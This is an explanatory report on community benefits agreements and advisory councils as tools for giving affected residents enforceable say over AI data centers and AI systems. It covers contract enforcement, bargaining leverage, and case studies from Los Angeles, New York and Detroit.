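# Benefits Agreements and Advisory Councils as Ways to Give Affected Communities Enforceable Say over AI

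## What benefits agreements and advisory councils are

A community benefits agreement (CBA) is a contract in which a company promises benefits or limits to a community, usually in return for the community's support or an end to its opposition. Since the early 2000s, coalitions of residents, churches and unions in American cities have signed CBAs with the builders of entertainment districts, housing projects and airports. The data centers that train and run artificial intelligence have renewed interest in CBAs. By September 2026, the governors of Pennsylvania, Illinois and Michigan had called on data center companies to sign agreements with host communities (Cheuk, 2026, *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*, Politico).

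An advisory council gives advice that a company or government may reject. Some councils replace a benefits agreement, and others work within one. Both agreements and councils offer affected people a part in decisions. Affected people are those whose lives change because of an AI system or its infrastructure, whether or not they use it. Taking part is weaker than enforceable say, which is the power to make a company or agency do, change or stop something, backed by a court, an arbitrator or a binding vote.

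### The bargain

*Community Benefits Agreements*, a book chapter by Gross from about 2009, gives the strictest common definition of a benefits agreement. It must be a legally binding private contract between community organizations and a project developer, the company that builds the stadium, mine or data center. The project developer commits to things like local hiring, affordable housing, living wages, parks or job training. In return, the community groups agree to support the project while the government decides whether to approve it. They may have to testify at hearings, write letters or simply keep quiet, and they usually also give up specified legal claims against the project. Both sides are bound, so the project developer can enforce the groups' promise of support.

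Some lawyers have asked whether a promise of support is enough to make a contract, since American law requires each side to give something the other bargained for. Gross thinks this doubt is weak because companies value public backing and freedom from lawsuits, and most courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair.

Most writers count an agreement in downtown Los Angeles as the first community benefits agreement. The owners of the Staples Center arena wanted to build an entertainment district next door, with a 45-story hotel and a 7,000-seat theater. They needed rezoning and at least $150 million in public subsidies. According to Been's 2010 law review article, *Community Benefits Agreements*, they also wanted approval before the mayor and several friendly council members reached their term limits. The arena's neighbors already had grievances. The Los Angeles Times, in *Staples Plan Spotlights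 ‘Invisible’ Communities* (2001), described four adults sharing an apartment who had collected $1,500 in parking tickets, equal to three months' rent, since the arena opened.

The newspaper counted 28 community groups, five unions and about 300 residents in the coalition that struck the deal in May 2001. The developer promised parks, job training, a hiring scheme for nearby low-income residents, and 100 to 160 affordable homes. In return, coalition members gave up their right to protest against the project. Some found this hard, and the director of one lead group told the paper that it normally backed people or yelled at them as the occasion required. A deal over a Hollywood complex came earlier, in 1998, but a city council member took part in those talks, and Been suggests that it may fit better among the conditions governments impose. Other cities took Los Angeles as their model, and Marantz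 (2015) later checked compliance with the 2001 deal in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*

### Neighboring arrangements

A zoning condition comes from the government. When a city allows a project only if the builder pays toward new roads or gives land for a school, lawyers call the demand an exaction. Been describes two limits that the US Supreme Court has placed on exactions. An exaction must have an "essential nexus" to the public interest that would have justified refusing the project (*Nollan*, 1987), and its size must be roughly proportional to the project's impact (*Dolan*, 1994). A city might fail those tests if it demanded a wage floor for hotel cleaners. A private coalition can ask for one because the limits restrain only governments, but it may lose that freedom if the city requires the CBA or writes it into its own approval.

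In a tax deal, much of the benefit flows from the public to the company. The deal is usually a tax abatement, in which a government reduces or waives taxes to attract a project. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) counts several such deals as CBAs. El Paso, Texas, gave Meta an 80% abatement of property taxes over 35 years. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, offered a 70% exemption for 20 years if the project created at least 31 full-time jobs paying $26.20 an hour or more. Cedar Rapids' conditions are real, but a city trading tax relief for jobs is making a different bargain from residents trading their support for limits on a project, and calling both CBAs obscures that difference.

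Seven of the largest AI companies have signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, whose commitments include paying for the grid upgrades their data centers require. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office called the pledge "non-binding" in *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) and chose firmer instruments: consent orders that the project developer signs with the state, permit conditions, and terms attached to a sales tax exemption. But the order gives residents no right to sue the state if it fails to follow through.

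Donations are simpler still. A gift may be generous without giving the town any control over how a data center runs. Hoplamazian (2026) reported in *Want an Animal Shelter?* that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, near a data center for OpenAI, and that Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Texas. Some offers fall between a donation and an agreement. NorthPoint Development proposed giving $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, in exchange for being allowed to build there, which some residents called a bribe.

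Gross would also exclude any document whose promises are too vague to enforce, whatever its title. The definition matters because published counts differ. At the start of September 2026, Cheuk found that only one community seemed to have made a deal with a data center company, while the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026), published within days, analyzed eight executed agreements. Any count of data center CBAs should therefore state what qualifies as one.

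### Who signs for the community

Gross's definition excludes agreements that only a city or county signs. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) includes them, and the agreement it examines, between Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and three companies, is of this type. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* calls the two types private and public.

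De Barbieri, a law professor writing in the Boston Fed's *Do Community Benefits Agreements Benefit Communities?* (2017), argues that government should stay out of these agreements. He writes that officials cannot commit their offices to enforcing future conditions, and that the Supreme Court's limits still apply to them when they negotiate. His model is a 99-year agreement that 25 organizations signed with the developers of an ice center planned for an empty armory in the Bronx. De Barbieri was on the coalition's legal team, and the developers still had no lease when he wrote, so the case is better evidence about negotiating an agreement than about delivering its benefits. His counterexample is a wind farm in Somerset County, Maine, where the county signed the agreement and its commissioners decide how to spend the fees. He accepts that this can work in a rural area with few voters, who can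 hold the commissioners directly to account.

The argument for a public agreement is that a city controls things the company needs, such as rezoning and utility connections. World Resources Institute finds that public agreements are becoming more common for data centers, while private ones remain rare because they require an organized and well-funded coalition. Both types can involve secrecy. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed non-disclosure agreements. Private coalitions can also bargain in secret, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whom they represent.

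Who signs the agreement also determines who can enforce it in court. If only the city signed, a resident who discovers a breach must normally persuade the city to act. The exception is a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign the contract but may enforce it because the parties made it for that person's benefit. A court might not treat residents as beneficiaries unless the contract clearly says they are.

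### Advice and veto

New York City's community boards review development proposals, but Been notes that the planning commission and elected officials may ignore their recommendations. Councils created by contract can be just as weak. Been's summary of the Los Angeles agreement lists an advisory committee to monitor the deal and "enforce its terms". But the clause that set up the committee provides for quarterly meetings and requires the developer to "seek the input" of the committee on matters such as traffic and waste, without requiring the developer to follow that input.

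A body with a veto can stop the project. In 2009 the New York City Council voted down an earlier plan for the same Bronx armory, a shopping mall, after the developer refused to guarantee living wages. Pennsylvania's 2026 order gives local governments something close to a veto over data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, because the state's environmental department may not issue permits until the project has local zoning approvals. In both cases elected officials hold the power, and residents must work through them. Giving a veto to the neighbors themselves is legally risky in the United States. Been reads the Supreme Court's few decisions on the point as suggesting that a zoning rule is unconstitutional if it lets neighbors block an ordinary land use with no limits on their discretion.

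Some designs fall in between. The World Resources Institute proposes community boards that could not refuse a data center but would have legal authority to order independent audits and trigger penalties.

### Leverage, capture and symbolism

A community has leverage when it can grant, withhold or delay something the other side needs. The test is what would happen if the community refused. In the Bronx, refusal ended the mall project. If a project would go ahead on the same schedule and terms despite a refusal, the community has no leverage, even if the company holds many meetings.

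A council or agreement is captured when its community representatives are chosen by, paid by or answerable to the party they should check. Appointment rules and budgets can show this without proof of bad faith. Gross describes a New York agreement that public officials orchestrated between a project developer and a "coalition-in-name-only" of three organizations, which reportedly had no independent lawyer. The city's community boards are also vulnerable, though less so, because the borough president can replace members whose views are unwelcome. World Resources Institute recommends that project developers pay into a municipal fund from which community groups hire their own lawyers and engineers. This is not capture as long as the company can neither direct the money nor cut it off.

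A process is symbolic if it doesn't change any decision. The test is whether anyone can name a result it changed, such as an added clause, a refused permit or a canceled purchase. Showing that a process is symbolic is harder than showing that it is captured, because a company may quietly drop a bad plan before any council sees it. An entirely independent council can still be symbolic if officials ignore all its advice.

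### Siting and behavior

Say over siting means having a say in where AI infrastructure goes and how it affects people nearby. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a technical review, lists the main concerns as competition for electricity, water and land, noise, traffic, pollution, and few permanent jobs for the public money involved. All the data center deals above concern siting.

Say over behavior and rollout concerns what the AI system itself decides, about whom, and when someone must change or stop it. This involves the AI developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses the system on people and may be a company or a public agency. Either may have no connection with the firm that built the data center.

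Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment, and the rental company screens her application with an AI system. The system confuses her with someone who was once evicted, and the company turns her down. She has never used the system and may not know it exists. The data center that produced her score could be a thousand miles away, and an agreement on its noise and water use would not help her, even if it were perfectly enforced. She needs someone who can make the rental company correct the score or stop relying on it.

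CBAs have occasionally extended beyond land use. Been mentions one in Minneapolis, where the company that won the contract for a citywide wireless network agreed to pay into a fund for affordable internet access, cheap hardware and training. The community's influence came from a public contract, and governments also buy AI systems under public contracts. But the promises Been lists concern money and access, not how a system treats people.

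### Five questions for any agreement

The *Community Benefits Program* (2001), the part of the Los Angeles contract that lists the benefits, mixes firm promises with very soft ones, so it helps show what to ask of any agreement or council.

1. Who is a party? In Los Angeles the coalition contracted with two companies, L.A. Arena Land Company and Flower Holdings. The shops and hotels that would later employ people had not yet arrived, so their duties had to come through their leases.

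2. What exactly does the company promise? It had to provide at least $1 million for parks and recreation, with a deadline. It also accepted a goal that 70% of jobs would pay a living wage, but the text counts the company as compliant "whether or not" it meets that goal, provided it follows the other steps, such as reporting and consultation.

3. Who can check it? The project developer reported on wages each year to a city council committee and could rely on its tenants' figures without investigating them. The city could inspect employers' hiring records. The coalition received a copy of the combined hiring report.

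4. Who can compel it? If talks over a hiring complaint failed, the program let the city enforce the policy through its own agreement with the project developer. Been reports that both the city and the community groups could enforce the CBA once the city's redevelopment agency had built it into such an agreement. The remedy matters as much as the right. Specific performance is a court order to do what the contract promised, as opposed to paying damages. A cure period, the time a party has to repair a breach before the other side may seek a remedy, can postpone any order. A letter of credit, a bank's undertaking to pay a stated sum if the promised payment does not arrive, can spare a community the lawsuit.

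5. What survives a sale or change? The Los Angeles hiring policy bound later owners, but it lapsed for each employer after five years of operation. Gross warns that newcomers to a project have little reason to care about groups whose support the project no longer needs. Data centers add another hazard, because the signatory is sometimes a standalone company created for that one site. World Resources Institute therefore wants the parent company to sign too. With an AI system, a promise can lose its object without any sale at all: the AI developer can replace the model while the contract, the deployer and the product's name stay the same.

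## Where a community's bargaining power comes from, and when it ends

Most community benefits agreements concern real estate, and Been argues that communities have power in them because they can slow down or block the approvals a project needs. A rough calculation shows what that power is worth to the company, and a second shows why it may stop mattering to the company once the permit is granted.

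### The price of delay

Suppose a project developer loses $10 million for every month its project is late, and opponents have a 50% chance of holding it up for six months. The expected cost of their opposition is:

0.5 × 6 months × $10 million = $30 million

A developer that looks only at expected cost should pay at most $30 million for an agreement that removes the risk. If the opponents also had a 5% chance of getting the project refused outright, and the project would have earned $400 million, that maximum would rise by $20 million.

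A community won't necessarily settle at the ceiling. Residents who expect $40 million in harm from noise and traffic have no reason to sell their support for $30 million. Others may accept far too little. Been points out that developers bargain for a living, while community groups may be unable to afford the research they need to decide what to ask for. The parties also often keep CBAs private, so groups can't easily look up what other neighborhoods got. A coalition that doesn't know about the $10 million figure might accept $3 million without realizing it could have asked for more.

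This power slightly outlasts the approval vote because opponents can still sue. Been notes that developers and their lenders are unlikely to spend much until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. A waiver of legal claims is therefore valuable to the developer. But Gross observes that by the time the project is approved, the community groups will have done everything they promised, while the developer will have hardly started. After that, the company's reasons to keep its word are its reputation, any future approvals it needs, and the remedies in the contract. The Partnership for Working Families, a network that campaigns for CBAs, therefore warns in *Common Challenges in Negotiating Community Benefits Agreements* (2016) against leaving details for later talks, when the community may have lost its leverage.

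### The price of a broken promise

Suppose a promise costs $5 million to keep, and the company expects a 20% chance of being caught and punished for breaking it. A penalty deters the company only if 20% of it is more than the $5 million saved by breaking the promise, so the penalty must exceed $25 million. Inspection rights can substitute for very large penalties, because if better monitoring raised the chance of punishment to 50%, a penalty just over $10 million would be enough.

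If a breach cost residents $5 million, American courts would rarely award $25 million, because ordinary contract damages only compensate the injured side for its loss. A company with a 20% chance of having to pay that $5 million would face an expected cost of only $1 million. The parties can fix a sum in advance, known as liquidated damages, but courts won't enforce an unreasonably large one. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted the usual limit from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, under which the sum must be reasonable given the loss and the difficulty of proving it. A coalition has some room in setting the sum, since nobody can say exactly what a job training program is worth to a neighborhood, but five times the cost of the program would still be hard to defend.

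A fixed sum can also be too small. According to Been, the 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, an arena and housing development in Brooklyn, let the developer escape its duty to provide a pre-apprentice training program by paying $500,000 once.

If a court can order the company to perform, a company that gets caught must spend the $5 million anyway, so any further cost has to exceed $20 million, rather than $25 million, to deter a breach. A judge might impose that cost even without a penalty clause, by forbidding the company to open the building until it complies. If delay costs the company $10 million a month, a halt of just over two months would be enough. Residents would also not have to prove the dollar value of a missing park.

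But an order with no halt or fine attached would deter no better than $5 million in damages, because the company would still escape four times out of five. A coalition also cannot count on getting an order. Under the Restatement sections reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*, courts have discretion over such orders and generally refuse them when money would be an adequate remedy.

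### What a court will enforce

A community benefits agreement (CBA) must be a valid contract before there can be any remedy for breaking it, and a contract requires consideration, meaning something each side gives in exchange. Gross answers doubts about consideration partly by pointing to the waiver of claims. Under the Restatement, giving up a legal claim normally counts as consideration if the other side bargained for it, even if the signer believes the claim is worthless. The doubt becomes serious when nobody on the community side promises anything. In 2006, several elected officials signed a CBA with the New York Yankees over a new stadium. The Partnership for Working Families questions whether it was a valid contract, because no community group signed it and only the team took on obligations.

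The next difficulty is who may sue. A coalition is usually an informal alliance with no clear membership, so most CBAs name the individual organizations as parties, according to Gross. A city can also enforce the terms if, as in Los Angeles, they become part of its development agreement, the contract with a developer that sets out how a project may go ahead. But Salkin (2007), in *Understanding Community Benefit Agreements*, notes that most states don't authorize local governments to make development agreements. In those states, enforcement often falls to the groups that signed and depends on how much they can pay lawyers.

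People who did not sign an agreement face a harder test when they try to enforce it, as the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.* (1974) shows. In 1969 three companies contracted with the US Department of Labor to open factories in a vacant Los Angeles jail, where they would train and employ 1,600 disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles for at least a year. Residents sued as third-party beneficiaries, alleging that the companies had received about $1.25 million, provided 276 jobs and wrongfully ended 229 of them. The court ruled against the residents by four votes to three.

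The majority accepted that the government had meant to help these residents, but held that this was not enough because nothing in the contracts showed an intention to make the companies directly liable to them. Two clauses suggested there was no such intention. A federal officer would decide disputes, and a company that failed to provide a job had to refund the government the amount the company was due to receive for that job. At Socoma, the largest of the three employers, the refund came to about $1,460 a job, while the residents put their loss at $5,550 a job.

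The judges also said a clause would have worked if it gave a specified class of people a direct right to the benefits, or to damages instead. The CBA for the Bronx armory has a similar clause, which lets any worker who is not paid the promised living wage sue the developer and, if successful, recover interest and legal fees.

Some promises fail because they contain nothing definite to enforce. If a company promises "good faith efforts" to hire local people and hires none, the coalition has to prove that the company didn't really try, often from records the company holds. The Atlantic Yards developers promised to work toward creating a high school, and to provide space for a health center "at rent and terms to be agreed upon". The second promise is especially weak because the developer no longer needs the community's agreement by the time the parties discuss the rent. In Pittsburgh's Hill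 District, the city, the county and the developers committed $1 million toward a grocery store by a set date, so a coalition could prove a breach from a bank statement.

A sale can also make it unclear who is bound by the agreement. A company that takes over a whole project normally takes over its duties. Gross finds the legal authorities complex and arguably in conflict on whether those duties bind the buyer of a single parcel who never expressly accepted them. He advises drafters to require every later owner, tenant and contractor to expressly accept the relevant duties when they join the project.

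### What a government may demand

A city could avoid many of these problems by making the benefits a condition of the permit, but then the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests would limit what it could demand. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the California courts' exemption from those tests for fees set by legislation. George Sheetz wanted to put a small prefabricated house on his land in California, and the county charged him $23,420 for road improvements under a fixed schedule, without estimating how much traffic his house would cause. As an example of the abuse the tests guard against, Justice Barrett described a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner lets it hold its holiday party in her backyard.

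The justices left open how closely a fee schedule must fit each property. In July 2025 a California appeals court upheld the fee, accepting fees for whole classes of development if the data were credible and the method reasonable (Best Best & Krieger, *Court of Appeal Upholds Traffic Impact Fee Post-Sheetz*, 2025). According to *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges, 2026), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which backed Sheetz, the California Supreme Court then removed the opinion's value as precedent, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. In January 2026 a California trial court applied *Sheetz* to the city of Patterson's fee schedule, but that ruling is not binding precedent either (Holland & Knight, 2026).

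This uncertainty affects the main alternative to CBAs, which is for cities to set standard rules on hiring, wages and housing for all large projects in low-income areas. Gross himself would prefer such rules, and considers project-by-project bargaining wasteful. After *Sheetz*, passing the rules as general legislation doesn't exempt them from the two tests, at least when they are permit conditions. Conditions on a subsidy are safer. Been writes that a government may attach almost any condition to money a developer is free to refuse.

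Been thinks that even a hint from officials that a project needs a CBA might subject a private agreement to the limits. Copying the CBA into the city's development agreement, her remedy for weak enforcement, carries the same risk.

### Who may speak for the community

The people who negotiate a CBA are usually unelected, and no law requires them to give notice or hold a hearing. Been adds that they rarely, if ever, put the deal to a vote of the whole community. They may therefore not represent it, but Gross thinks the need for leverage solves most of this problem. In his view, officials are unlikely to care what an unrepresentative group wants, so a developer has little reason to bargain with one, and a coalition has a strong reason to recruit widely.

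The delay calculation shows how this can fail. A developer pays to reduce the risk of delay, and can buy that reduction from whichever groups will settle for the least. Suppose three groups in a coalition of ten settle separately for $1 million each, and their departure cuts the chance of a six-month delay from 50% to 20%. The developer has spent $3 million to reduce the expected cost of delay by $18 million. The most the other seven groups can hope for has fallen from $30 million to $12 million.

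Each of the three may have acted sensibly from its own point of view. A grant pays an organization's staff, while the benefits of a park or a wage floor go mostly to people outside the organization. Side payments do occur. The Atlantic Yards developer gave one group $100,000 shortly after the CBA was signed.

Officials may also be content with a narrow coalition. Been observes that a CBA helps politicians justify voting for an unpopular project, and three signatures might serve that purpose as well as thirty. Rosado (2015), in *What Will the Neighbors Say?*, compared campaigns in California, New York, Wisconsin and Florida, and divided the resulting agreements into "inclusive" and "political patronage" types. The relationship between the civic groups and the officials whose district contained the project best explained the differences. This supports Been's worry more than Gross's confidence,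 although Gross also blames heavy-handed officials for New York's worst agreements.

De Barbieri argues in his Boston Fed article that coalitions formed only to sign an agreement don't represent the community, and that nobody should call their deals community benefits agreements. This keeps the term accurate but does little for residents, because the developer can still show the document to the city council as proof of local support.

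### Been's other objections, and the replies

Been also argues that CBAs can harm the rest of a city. One neighborhood's deal for affordable housing may use up public subsidies that another needs more, and neighborhoods without large projects have nothing to bargain over. Officials may approve a bad project because of the benefits attached to it, and excessive demands may drive away projects worth having. *Community Benefits Agreements in a Value Capture Context* reports that critics have described CBAs as bribes.

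She recommends that cities disregard CBAs in land use decisions unless the negotiations were open, the negotiators representative and the terms enforceable. She would also limit their influence on those decisions to matters that land use law covers, which would exclude living wages. She acknowledges that her concerns come from observing existing agreements and from the history of similar bargaining, not from studies of results.

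Gross answers the charge of extortion by arguing that public hearings exist so that residents can tell officials what they think of a project, and that residents may make their support conditional. He largely agrees with Been on citywide fairness. He sees the demand for CBAs as a criticism of local governments that have failed to impose and enforce such terms themselves, and he hopes better policies will make the agreements less necessary. The Partnership for Working Families accepts much of Been's practical critique and lists handpicked signatories, secret negotiations and cheap buyouts among the warning signs of a weak CBA.

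Been's case is therefore strongest on representation and enforcement, where defenders of benefits agreements recognize the same faults. The claim that neighborhoods divert benefits from the wider city is less convincing for benefits such as wage floors, which the city might have had no power to demand in exchange for a permit. Benefits agreements also look better when compared with the ordinary planning process, since Been reports a suspicion that officials side with developers because they depend on developers' campaign contributions.

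### Consultation and control

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation by how much power people have over the outcome, a test that can be applied to both CBAs and advisory councils. The ladder draws on American urban renewal and antipoverty programs and has eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win residents' support or to "cure" them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, in which people can hear and speak, and may even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens can negotiate on real terms only once they reach the sixth rung, partnership. The top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, give them most of the votes or full management.

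Consultation can change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those stores gave credit and cashed their welfare checks, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighborhood instead. But the planners had no obligation to listen. In New Haven, officials asked 300 residents at a meeting to raise their hands if they favored a health clinic, and described this as participation in planning.

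Arnstein's ladder doesn't account for change over time, which matters a great deal with a community benefits agreement. A coalition negotiating before a project is approved is on the partnership rung. A year later, the same people may sit on a committee whose advice the developer can reject, and unless the contract gives them a remedy, they have dropped to placation. The ladder also treats citizens and powerholders as uniform blocs, as Arnstein acknowledged. A coalition's leaders may bargain as partners while most of their neighbors have never heard of the talks.

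### Software without a site

A data center needs land, a grid connection and usually a permit. An AI model can reach people in a city without any of these in that city, and if one place resists, the developer can launch it elsewhere. Suppose residents' objections had a 1% chance of delaying a launch by one week. If delay cost $10 million a month, the most the company should pay for their support would be about $25,000, compared with $30 million for the data center. On this reasoning, AI developers will readily consult affected people but seldom make promises those people can enforce.

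Breaches are also harder to catch. Neighbors can hear a data center's cooling fans, but a rejected tenant may never learn that software scored her application. If a company would save $5 million by breaking a promise, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million to deter it at a 20% chance of punishment, and $250 million at a 2% chance. Rejected tenants also don't share a street or union hall, so a coalition would be hard to organize, and a company could more easily choose its own "community" to deal with.

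The prediction is weaker where a local body controls something the company wants, such as a public contract, as with the Minneapolis wireless network. A city that buys an AI system can't stop the model's release, but it can refuse to sign or renew the contract. That power belongs to the city, so a tenant or benefits claimant whom the system assesses must persuade officials to use it.

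## Follow-up studies of urban benefits agreements

Few people have gone back to check whether a community benefits agreement delivered what it promised. In 2010 both Been and Laura Wolf-Powers, a planning scholar, noted how little evidence there was of results. Marantz tried to fill this gap in 2015 by studying the 2001 agreement for the entertainment district in downtown Los Angeles. He chose it because it had the features that advocates recommend, including a broad coalition, experienced lawyers, a public text and a right for the community groups to sue on their own.

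### Los Angeles

Marantz compared the contract with public records and interviewed 30 people, including city officials, lawyers, organizers and employees of development firms. He wanted to know whether the company had kept its promises on jobs, housing and parks, and whether the neighborhood had gained anything that existing laws and contracts would not have provided.

The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), had to report every year on how many jobs in the district paid a living wage, but it filed no report until 2014. The city received the first one on the day Marantz emailed AEG's lawyer to ask for a report, and he thinks his research may have prompted it.

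That report covered 2013 and counted 3,430 living wage jobs out of 4,667, or 73%, against a goal of 70%. But it included 613 jobs at the Staples Center arena, which the agreement excludes from the calculation. Nearly all of the arena jobs paid a living wage, and excluding them lowers the share to 69.6%, just short of the goal. AEG noted that the arena's employees also work elsewhere in the district.

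The share of jobs that qualified also varied widely around the average. All 1,089 hotel jobs qualified, but the hotels have union contracts, and the agreement counts any job under a union contract as a living wage job whatever it pays. In restaurants and cafes, only 237 of 1,213 jobs qualified. Marantz could not say how much the CBA had contributed even to the high figures. The city's living wage law probably covered many of the employers already, and some tenants, such as a law firm and a broadcaster, would have had to pay well anyway.

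Nobody knows whether local people got the jobs. The agreement set a goal of filling half of them with targeted applicants, such as low-income residents living within three miles, and a nonprofit was supposed to report on this annually. Marantz repeatedly asked the nonprofit for a report but never received one, and neither the city clerk nor AEG had a record of one. AEG kept its promise to consult the coalition about prospective tenants, but an AEG executive said the consultation never affected which tenants it chose.

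For every five homes built in the district, the contract required developers to "develop or cause to be developed" one affordable home there or nearby, but it did not define the quoted phrase. The vagueness did little harm at first because, under the city's own agreement with AEG, the city would not issue building permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until 40 affordable ones existed.

By 2005 AEG had sold some of the land, and it asked the city to clarify what everyone owed. The city capped future contributions at $40,000 for each affordable home, with no adjustment for inflation. Coalition members objected that this was too little to build a home, but the wording of the CBA gave them little legal recourse.

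Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million, roughly a tenth of the housing's cost. The CBA gave priority to homes suitable for families, but 200 of the 377 affordable units were dormitory rooms for young people in a job training program. After a coalition lawyer protested, the coalition agreed not to pursue the objection in exchange for contributions to a community land trust. AEG and another developer's parent company gave $200,000 each.

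Metropolitan Lofts, a building one block away, offers a rough comparison. It had no CBA, but it used federal housing tax credits, and the city's redevelopment agency made it reserve at least 20% of its 264 units for tenants earning no more than half the area's median income. The CBA required only 6% of homes to be for tenants with incomes that low. But Metropolitan Lofts has no apartments with three or four bedrooms, while the housing linked to the CBA has 84. The agreement may therefore have done more to provide large apartments than to make housing affordable.

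AEG paid the full $1 million it had promised for parks and recreation. Half went to improvements at a city park, which were finished on time. The other half went to a recreation center that opened in October 2013, almost six years late, and needed at least $5.9 million in public subsidies. The $1 million may not have added to what AEG would have paid anyway, since AEG could ask the city to deduct it from the park fees that any developer pays. The coalition had promised to support that request. Marantz could not find out how much AEG deducted.

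This bothered the coalition less than one might expect. An audit had found the city's parks department slow to spend developers' fees, and one of the coalition's lawyers told Marantz that the groups wanted money they could control. The agreement worked by that measure, because it steered private and public spending toward neighborhoods that had been getting little. The coalition also gained its own right to enforce the city's living wage law in the district. An evaluation had already called the city's enforcement "remarkably passive", but Marantz found no evidence that the coalition ever used this right.

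The 2005 revision came four years after the coalition had given AEG its support, by which time the coalition had little left to withhold. In *Community Benefits*, Rosen (2023) describes more generally how, without accountability, a project's backers can neglect their commitments once construction moves forward. Rosen studied agreements in Los Angeles, Atlanta, Seattle and Milwaukee, and asked who controls the delivery of benefits as well as who receives them. No single party controlled delivery in downtown Los Angeles, where AEG, two city agencies, a nonprofit and subsequent landowners were each responsible for part of it.

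### New York

Rosado's chapter on political patronage covers three of New York's best-known agreements, those for the Atlantic Yards development in Brooklyn, the new Yankee Stadium in the Bronx and Columbia University's expansion into West Harlem. It also covers projects in Oakland and San Francisco, so the pattern is not limited to New York.

Complaints went beyond the developer's payment to one group at Atlantic Yards and the lack of any community signatory at Yankee Stadium. Marantz mentions allegations of financial impropriety, unenforceable terms and poor representation in prominent agreements outside Los Angeles. One of his sources is a 2009 news report that a former administrator had sued the Yankees' Bronx charity. Such allegations are a reason to distrust these agreements, but they are not evidence of how many of the promised jobs or homes were delivered.

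The agreement for an ice center in the Kingsbridge Armory, also in the Bronx, had a much broader coalition behind it. De Barbieri, the coalition's lawyer, wrote in an account for the Boston Fed that a local council member demanded a large payment to a charity connected to him in return for his support. The developers refused. They promised the community groups $8 million toward community space, $1 million a year in free or discounted use of the ice, and a share of rink revenue. Organizers had by then worked on the armory for 17 years. In 2017 the developers still had no lease, and a benefits agreement pays out very little until the project is built.

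### Detroit makes negotiation compulsory

In all these cases, a developer could have refused to negotiate. In November 2016, Detroit voters removed that option for some projects by passing the first community benefits ordinance in a major American city. *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance* (Saha, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) describes two rival versions on the ballot.

Local groups wrote Proposal A, which would have covered projects worth $15 million or more that received at least $300,000 in tax incentives. It would have required developers to sign a binding contract with neighborhood representatives. The city council's Proposal B, which the mayor and the business community supported, covered only projects worth $75 million or more that received at least $1 million in property tax relief or city land. Proposal B won 53% of the vote and Proposal A 46%.

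Under the winning version, the neighborhood does not sign anything enforceable. A later draft amendment, the City of Detroit's *Detroit Community Benefits Ordinance* (2023), defines the benefits provision as an agreement between the planning director and the developer. The neighborhood takes part through a Neighborhood Advisory Council, whose concerns the agreement is supposed to address.

### Detroit's Neighborhood Advisory Councils

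Each project gets a new council of nine people. The planning department maps an impact area, which must include the census tracts or block groups where the project is located, and invites its residents to a meeting to nominate candidates. At a second meeting, the residents elect two members. The planning department then chooses four, the city council members who represent the whole city choose two, and the city council member for the district chooses one.

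So the government that will sign the contract, and that often wants the project built, chooses seven of the nine members. This is one sign of a captured body, although all nine must live in the area and be nominated by a resident. City officials told Saha and colleagues that they use their choices to balance a council's demographics, geography and length of residence. Members of past councils were less convinced. One said that officials "pretend to be a neutral facilitator" while siding with the developer, and the paper cites Wolf-Powers's 2010 article among the studies that find local governments tend to favor developers.

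The boundaries of a project's impact area can also be disputed. Sugar Law Center's *A unique Detroit ordinance gives residents a say in major projects* (2023) reports a complaint about a hospital expansion from Tonya Myers Phillips, one of the center's attorneys. She said the city had drawn the smallest impact area the law allowed and had left out a block club that had dealt with the hospital for years.

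Once the nine members are in place, they give the developer a list of requests. The developer accepts each one, proposes a change or rejects it with reasons. The whole process usually takes two or three months, with four to nine public meetings. The advisory council then votes on the package, but the city council makes the decision and is not bound by that vote. According to the Network for Public Health Law's 2026 review, *Celebrating 10 Years of Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance*, planning officials must tell the city council how they will address each of the neighborhood's concerns, or why they will not.

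The ordinance therefore guarantees residents a hearing and a written answer, but their leverage depends on politics. One former member told Saha and colleagues that by the time a council forms, the project is "already a done deal", because the developer may have been talking to the city for years. Officials replied that they need a settled plan before anyone can negotiate over it, and that long negotiations can endanger a project. Berglund (2020), an earlier analysis that the paper summarizes, found that councils did better where residents were already organized.

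### Enforcement by the city

Detroit's city government can enforce its agreements with developers, although Michigan Public (2018) reported early complaints that they were unenforceable. Twice a year, the city's Civil Rights, Inclusion and Opportunity Department sends developers a form to report their progress. If a commitment falls behind, the department marks it "off track" and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem. Residents cannot enforce the agreements themselves, but they can take complaints to their advisory council, which can ask an enforcement committee of city officials to investigate.

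Neither the department nor the committee can fine anyone. The city council can take back subsidies, cancel land sales or charge fees, and the city can sue. Saha and colleagues' interviewees said that, as of 2024, the council had never punished a developer. Some also doubted that the department had enough staff. In early 2020 it had one person monitoring developers' commitments, and the agreements signed between 2017 and 2021 contain more than 375 commitments.

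In 2019 Fiat Chrysler, now Stellantis, promised $13.8 million in community investments under this system as part of a car factory expansion in a mostly Black neighborhood where the asthma rate was three times the state average. It also promised to obey all environmental laws. When the expansion opened in 2021, neighbors complained of foul smells, headaches and irritated eyes. The city's compliance report that August listed none of the company's commitments as off track.

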